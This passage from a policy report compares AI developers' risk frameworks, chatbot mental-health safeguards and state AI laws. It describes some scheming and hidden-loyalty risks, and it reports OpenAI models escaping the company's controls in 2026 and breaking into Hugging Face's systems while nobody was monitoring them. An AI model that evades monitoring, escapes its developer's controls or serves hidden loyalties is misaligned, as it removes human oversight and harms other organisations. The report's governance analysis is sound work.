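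A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI published a 120-day plan. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes stronger protections for teenagers, an option to add trusted contacts, and a system that sends some sensitive conversations to a more careful model. OpenAI said this work was already under way. The lawsuit may have affected how quickly the company acted and what it announced, but we cannot conclude from the timing that the lawsuit prompted the work.

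The role of clinicians is better documented. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* credits more than 170 mental health experts with helping the model recognize distress and respond with care. OpenAI also wrote new tests and used them to compare the August and October versions, scoring each by the share of its answers that did not break the company's rules.

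| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm: users expressing intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The improvement is large, but OpenAI wrote the rules and the tests, changed the model, and used other AI models to grade the answers. It also warned that the tests were new and might change. OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. Neither became a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework.

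Clinicians could also influence what counts as a good answer. If somebody tells a chatbot that life is not worth living, and the chatbot gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation, a simple test might count the response as safe. But Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that a person in crisis could feel abandoned. They describe research by Judd and colleagues, who found that one open model became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk, which is contrary to clinical practice.

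Models can also be too cautious with some questions and too open with others. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a RAND study of three chatbots in which Google's Gemini would not give the number of Americans who die by suicide each year, while ChatGPT and Claude sometimes directly answered questions about how lethal particular methods are.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also found that keeping a model's answers safe gets harder as a conversation continues. OpenAI later reported that, in another test it ran itself, an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm.

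As of February 2026, Anthropic used a classifier to display a crisis banner and ran automated checks for whether Claude agreed with a user's hopeless thoughts. Google redirected people to crisis services without continuing the conversation. Meta gave outside developers optional tools. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy on self-harm at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people together at OpenAI's New York offices to discuss common standards. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, clinicians, and people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Participants broadly agreed that companies testing their own systems by their own standards was not enough, and made a shared benchmark a priority. Until the companies agree on one, nobody can use their scores to compare ChatGPT with Claude or Gemini. In October,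 Partnership on AI announced eight new partners working on mental health.

Legislators have also begun to act. California's Senate Bill 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), by the American consumer group Public Citizen, proposes a model law to protect children. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes documented emotional harm to adults and minors, but warns that scientific evidence on minors is limited. It also rejects basing policy distinctions on whether a company markets a chatbot as a companion, since people seek intimacy and support from other chatbots too.

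### Concentration of power

Some researchers worry that AI could let a small group gain lasting control over a country or an economy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work might obey a head of state or the head of an AI company without question. Somebody could also secretly train a model to serve one person's interests.

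A capability threshold would cover only part of this danger, because models able to run a military operation are a greater threat if one person controls them than if courts, lawmakers and rival institutions have access to similar models. A developer could instead test models for hidden loyalties, using methods like those for detecting scheming, and limit any one employee's authority over them.

Developers address concentration of power mainly in documents that set no threshold. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, prohibits the model from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. The EU Code also includes concentration of power among its examples of further risks, but OpenAI leaves it out of the public framework for its legal duties.

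### Do these harms need other tools?

Developers can argue that thresholds are for sudden, irreversible disasters, as the Frontier Model Forum's criteria suggest, and that other tools are better for other harms. OpenAI's work on mental health partly supports this. The company found a weakness in a model already in use and released an improved version within weeks, without needing to predict every dangerous conversation.

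Critics can reply that none of these other tools commits a company to withhold a model, and the same episode also supports their argument. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it was still working on better tests for mental and emotional distress. In its later test, the August version gave acceptable answers to fewer than a third of the mental health prompts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, but a company that had promised to test for this before release might have found the problem before people in distress encountered it.

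Withholding the model might not have protected users, though. OpenAI said that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than earlier models, so a delay could have left people with a worse chatbot, which a fixed minimum score would not reflect.

A more suitable commitment would be to compare each new model with the one it replaces, and to withhold the new one if it does worse on tests that outside clinicians have approved. For a new product, such as a voice companion for teenagers, a minimum score would make more sense, because nobody depends on the product yet and a delay would do users little harm. Developers are therefore right that many of these harms don't need capability thresholds, but this does not justify making no promise to delay releases.

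Their argument is weakest for concentration of power. A usage rule works only if the company enforces it, and in some of the cases that worry researchers, the company's own leaders are seeking power.

### Consultation without a vote

Some civil society groups have concluded that taking part helps companies more than it changes them. Access Now, a digital rights organization, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had not found that the partnership changed the attitudes of member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically.

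The launch of the 2023 guidance gives some support to this complaint. Partnership on AI (2023) published praise from senior figures at Meta and Microsoft, including Meta's vice president for AI research, who called the guidance one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. But it also stated that the guidance did not represent the views of the contributors or their employers. Companies could associate themselves with a broad list of harms without promising to act on it. Seven months later in Seoul, several of them promised frameworks for severe risks only.

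Civil society members did not necessarily think that taking part gave them power. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union, who sat on the steering committee, called the guidance a critical contribution but said that updated regulation was urgently needed.

Groups that make recommendations from outside have not always done better. Center for American Progress' *AI Developers Fail To Shore Up Third-Party Safeguards, CAP Report Says* describes the think tank's review of six leading developers, six months after it recommended safeguards for products that other firms build on their models. None had made the recommended changes. However, the think tank was judging companies by its own proposals, which they might have had good reasons to reject.

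The mental health work is the best evidence against the complaint, because OpenAI changed both a model and its tests with clinicians' help. But OpenAI measured its success by how often answers fell short of "our desired behavior", so the company still set the standard. The rules of the March 2026 workshop make it hard to trace anyone's influence, since participants could repeat what they heard but needed permission to say who had said it.

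Participants at the workshop wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation records, so that researchers could study them without relying on a single company. Partnership on AI is also trying to set up a permanent advisory group of companies, clinicians, evaluators and people with experience of suicide or self-harm. As Saltz and Leibowicz describe these plans, neither body would have the power to stop a release.

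## Have the developers' lists grown wider or more alike?

The leading developers' lists of tracked hazards are about as long as they were at the start and overlap no more than before. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 13 entries between them in their first frameworks and have 12 in their latest ones. Companies that wrote frameworks later mostly chose the same core of weapons, cyberattack and some form of loss of control. But if one also counts hazards that companies name without setting a threshold, the lists have grown and become more alike.

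### Counting the hazards

The table shows the framework versions in which the first three companies changed their lists. "Yes" means the framework sets a threshold for the hazard and commits the company to test for it. "Partly" means the company only studies the hazard, uses it as a signal for more testing, or covers it under another heading. "Added" marks a new threshold. "Demoted" means the hazard lost its threshold but stayed in the framework, and "removed" means the framework no longer covers it.

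| Hazard | Anthropic, Sept 2023 | Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Anthropic, Feb 2026 | OpenAI, Dec 2023 | OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind, Sept 2025 and Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Removed | Yes | Demoted | No | Added | Yes |
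| Cyberattack | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | Added | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General autonomy or self-replication | Yes | Demoted | Partly | Yes | Demoted | Yes | Removed | No |
| Misaligned or scheming models | No | Partly | Added | No | Partly | No | Added | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | No | No | Yes | Removed | No | No | Added |
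| Hazards with a threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Some of these entries are matters of judgment. OpenAI's 2023 category for model autonomy fills two rows because it covered both self-replication and AI research, which OpenAI later called "distinct aspects" of it. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a general threshold for catastrophic misuse that could include a cyberattack but did not single it out. Its February 2026 policy has an entry for sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive systems, and this entry is counted here as misalignment. OpenAI's April 2025 list appears to be its latest, and OpenAI was still using that framework when it rated Astra in September 2026.

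The three companies' first frameworks listed 13 hazards in total (3, 6 and 4), and their latest list 12 (3, 3 and 6). In between, the companies added five thresholds and dropped six. Anthropic's total never changed, but biological and chemical weapons are the only hazard on both its first and latest lists.

At the start, all three companies tracked two of the same hazards, biological or chemical weapons and general autonomy. They still have two in common, but automated AI research has replaced general autonomy.

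Another way to measure similarity is to take two companies at a time and calculate the share of hazards tracked by at least one that are tracked by both.

| Pair | First frameworks | Latest frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2 of 5 | 3 of 6 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Average | 52% | 50% |

Grouping the hazards more broadly does not change the result. With only four categories (weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation), the three companies had nine entries at first and have nine now. The only change is that OpenAI stopped tracking manipulation and Google DeepMind started. Counting Anthropic's partial coverage of cyberattack would raise both totals to ten.

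Counting every partial or demoted entry changes the result. The total then rises from 14 in the first frameworks to 17 in the current ones, and the number of hazards on all three lists rises from three to four. Misaligned models account for the increase, because none of the first frameworks had an entry for them and all three companies now deal with them in some way. OpenAI still has no threshold for them in its voluntary framework.

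### Companies that came later

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI first published frameworks or draft frameworks in early 2025. The next table uses the versions METR compared in December 2025. The companies may have revised them since.

| Hazard | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
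| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| General autonomy or self-replication | No | Yes | No | No |
| Misaligned or scheming models | No | No | No | Yes, as "loss of control" |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | No | No | No |
| Hazards with a threshold | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Adding the latest lists of the first three companies brings the total to 27 entries, or just under four per company. All seven companies track biological or chemical weapons, six track cyberattack and five track automated AI research. In the broader grouping, every company except Meta covers some form of loss of control. Only Google DeepMind tracks manipulation.

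The industry's lists therefore look alike mainly because newcomers started with the same few hazards. Revisions by companies that already had frameworks did not make their lists more alike.

METR's full comparison of twelve companies shows a similar pattern. All the policies except Cohere's cover biological weapons, and all except Naver's cover cyberattack in some form, if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six cover automated AI research, which METR names as one of the three most common threat models, but nuclear and radiological weapons would tie with it if METR counted them separately from CBRN weapons. Two policies cover manipulation, and two cover unlawful discrimination.

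For the seven companies in the tables, METR's list differs only in that it includes Anthropic's work on cyberattack. METR recorded the hazards each policy covers, whether or not they have a threshold. Three of the twelve companies (Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) set no capability thresholds.

Two companies can also use the same heading for very different standards. OpenAI's highest level for automated AI research requires either a superhuman AI researcher or a model that speeds up progress to five times its 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so a model could cross it and still be far from OpenAI's highest level. Such a model might reach OpenAI's lower level, equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires only stronger security controls.

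### Why do the lists share a core?

No single cause explains why the lists share a core of hazards. Shared advisers and templates probably explain why the frameworks have a similar format, and companies' criteria for listing a hazard explain some of the removals. The law's influence is clearest in the documents that companies write for regulators. The most likely reason that nearly every company lists biological weapons and cyberattack is that the companies actually agree on how severe these hazards are.

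Companies have copied the format of each other's policies more closely than the lists of hazards. All twelve policies that METR compared describe safeguards for releasing a model, arrangements for accountability and a way to update the policy. Some hazard headings match too. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had the same three as Anthropic: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. OpenAI lists outside consultations, published research and "updated frameworks from industry peers" among the influences on its 2025 revision.

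But the three oldest lists have not grown more alike as the companies read each other's revisions, which they should have if copying were the main cause. The best evidence on copying would be early drafts and dated records of the advice companies received. For example, it would support the copying explanation if Amazon's drafts included automated AI research only after its staff had consulted Anthropic or the Frontier Model Forum.

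#### A list from outside the Forum

A developer with fewer ties to these companies provides a partial test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum and signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU's Code. It wrote its 2025 framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. The framework covers seven areas:

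| Area in the Shanghai framework | Google DeepMind | OpenAI's voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Threshold | Threshold |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Threshold | Product safety |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Threshold | Threshold |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Threshold | Research |
| Self-replication | None | Research |
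| Collusion between AI systems | None of its own | Research, as part of "Undermining Safeguards" |

The laboratory chose a similar core set of hazards without belonging to the Forum or having a legal duty under American or European law, so a company can choose these hazards without either. Its list is also wider than most and includes self-replication, which the three leading American developers had stopped tracking by then, and manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. When the laboratory's researchers tested recent models, most were in the middle of three danger zones for persuasion, and none crossed a "red line" in any area.

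This is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it might appear, because the laboratory's researchers can easily read papers by METR and Apollo Research, the two organizations best known for their work on self-replication and scheming. The framework would be more persuasive if the laboratory had published how it chose the seven areas and which others it considered.

#### Criteria that favor sudden, measurable harms

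OpenAI published its criteria for tracking a hazard in April 2025, sixteen months after its first list. The criteria cannot explain why the first list included weapons and cyberattack, but they are consistent with what the company later removed or demoted. For example, OpenAI dropped the threshold for self-replication because it thought the threat model was not yet mature enough.

OpenAI seems to apply the criteria less strictly to automated AI research. It kept this hazard because a rapid acceleration in AI could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". That may be a good reason to worry, but the path to harm is much vaguer than the path from a model's laboratory advice to a biological attack. A critic could say that job losses or political manipulation also have serious, hard-to-predict consequences.

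A list of the hazards that OpenAI considered and rejected, with the criterion each one failed, would show whether the company uses its criteria to choose hazards or mainly to justify choices it has already made. Another sign would be whether OpenAI restored a hazard to its list after researchers built the good test it had lacked. OpenAI has not restored persuasion, despite the large experiments of 2025.

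#### Legal definitions of catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table compares the two laws with OpenAI's voluntary framework.

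| | People harmed | Economic damage | How the harm happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; a model evading the control of its developer or user |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators first passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | A CBRN weapon; conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it |
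| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement |

New York later amended its law to follow California's more closely. Neither state's definition includes influencing elections or public opinion, so of the three sets of rules, only the EU's requires developers to consider manipulation.

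California law treats cyberattacks more narrowly than most companies do in one respect. If a criminal used a model to find flaws in a hospital's network and directed each step of the attack himself, the attack might meet a company's cyber threshold but fall outside the legal definition because a person was in charge.

The common core of hazards is older than these laws. OpenAI tracked weapons, cyberattack and autonomy in 2023, two years before California's governor signed Senate Bill 53. Legislators could consult the companies' frameworks when they wrote their definitions, so some of the influence probably went from the companies to the law.

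Legal wording does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its definition of loss of control includes any autonomous conduct that would amount to "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it. California's law names the same four crimes, and a safety team choosing its own examples would be unlikely to pick exactly these. The document also sets levels for a model's ability to work alone and its ability to evade monitoring. OpenAI's voluntary framework treats these abilities only as research topics. OpenAI calls the levels exploratory, but counting them would raise its total in the first table from three to five.

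The law has therefore widened what OpenAI writes down for regulators, while its voluntary list has stayed the same. The start of New York's law and the next revision of the EU's Code will be further tests of whether legal definitions change voluntary lists. If several companies adopt the wording of a new legal definition in their voluntary lists within a few months, the law would be a good explanation for those changes too.

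#### Agreement about severity

Almost every developer, including the laboratory in Shanghai, lists biological weapons and cyberattack. Both could kill many people or do enormous damage, so real concern is probably part of the reason developers list them.

Companies consider how much a model could add to a danger as well as how severe the danger is. Only four of the seven companies track nuclear weapons, although a nuclear weapon can be at least as destructive as a cyberattack. A model may add little to the nuclear danger if the main obstacle is getting hold of nuclear material. Companies that agree on a hazard's severity could therefore still disagree about whether to track it.

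Researchers could investigate at fairly low cost why the developers' lists overlap. They could ask specialists who have never advised an AI developer to rank a long list of hazards, first by severity and then by how much AI adds to the danger, without showing the specialists any company's framework. If most put weapons, cyberattack and loss of control at the top, the overlap would look like sound judgment. If many ranked manipulation or concentration of power just as highly, it would look more like a habit of the industry.

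### Did the Hugging Face incident change more than advice had?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models, mainly one used only for internal research, escaped the company's controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI had already described this kind of danger in its 2025 framework. It warned that a model with both cyber ability and long-range autonomy might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, and that OpenAI could then become unable to manage every other risk. The problem was more in when and where the company applied its safeguards. The framework deals mainly with models that OpenAI plans to release and major new agents it uses internally, although it allows for earlier checks. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used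 tools, and Constantin reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It strengthened the barriers around such work and required monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If an alarm suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false and should pause the work if they can't. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reports a two-week pause in some training and a hold on the company's largest planned run.

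Advice on a closely related subject had achieved much less in February, when OpenAI rejected safety experts' complaint about missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The incident made the danger much harder to dispute and also harmed another company.

The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was also preparing for Astra. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company as saying that the new measures were not solely a response to the breach. OpenAI's own account helps separate the two causes. The first restrictions on running code came straight after the incident. The rule that staff must monitor Astra whenever it uses tools came after 7 August, when the company decided the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

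Outside ideas also influenced what OpenAI did next. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used safety cases, and researchers outside OpenAI had proposed them for AI well before the breach, which seems to have given OpenAI a reason to hurry.

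None of these changes added a hazard to the tracked list. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* arranged the company's safeguards by stage, from research to internal use to public release. The October revision of the Model Spec, which CNA connected to scrutiny after the breach, concerns how models should behave. All the additions in the tables came before July 2026, and most concerned harms that no AI system had yet caused. Developers had listed hazards based on research and argument, but OpenAI paid for some of the safeguards only after an incident.

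OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level under the old version.

OpenAI could still add a hazard to its list in the rewrite because of the incident. The most likely addition is long-range autonomy, which was at the center of the dispute in February. The company has already said it might track self-replication again. A new threshold for either would be the first in OpenAI's voluntary framework to follow a harm caused by its own models.
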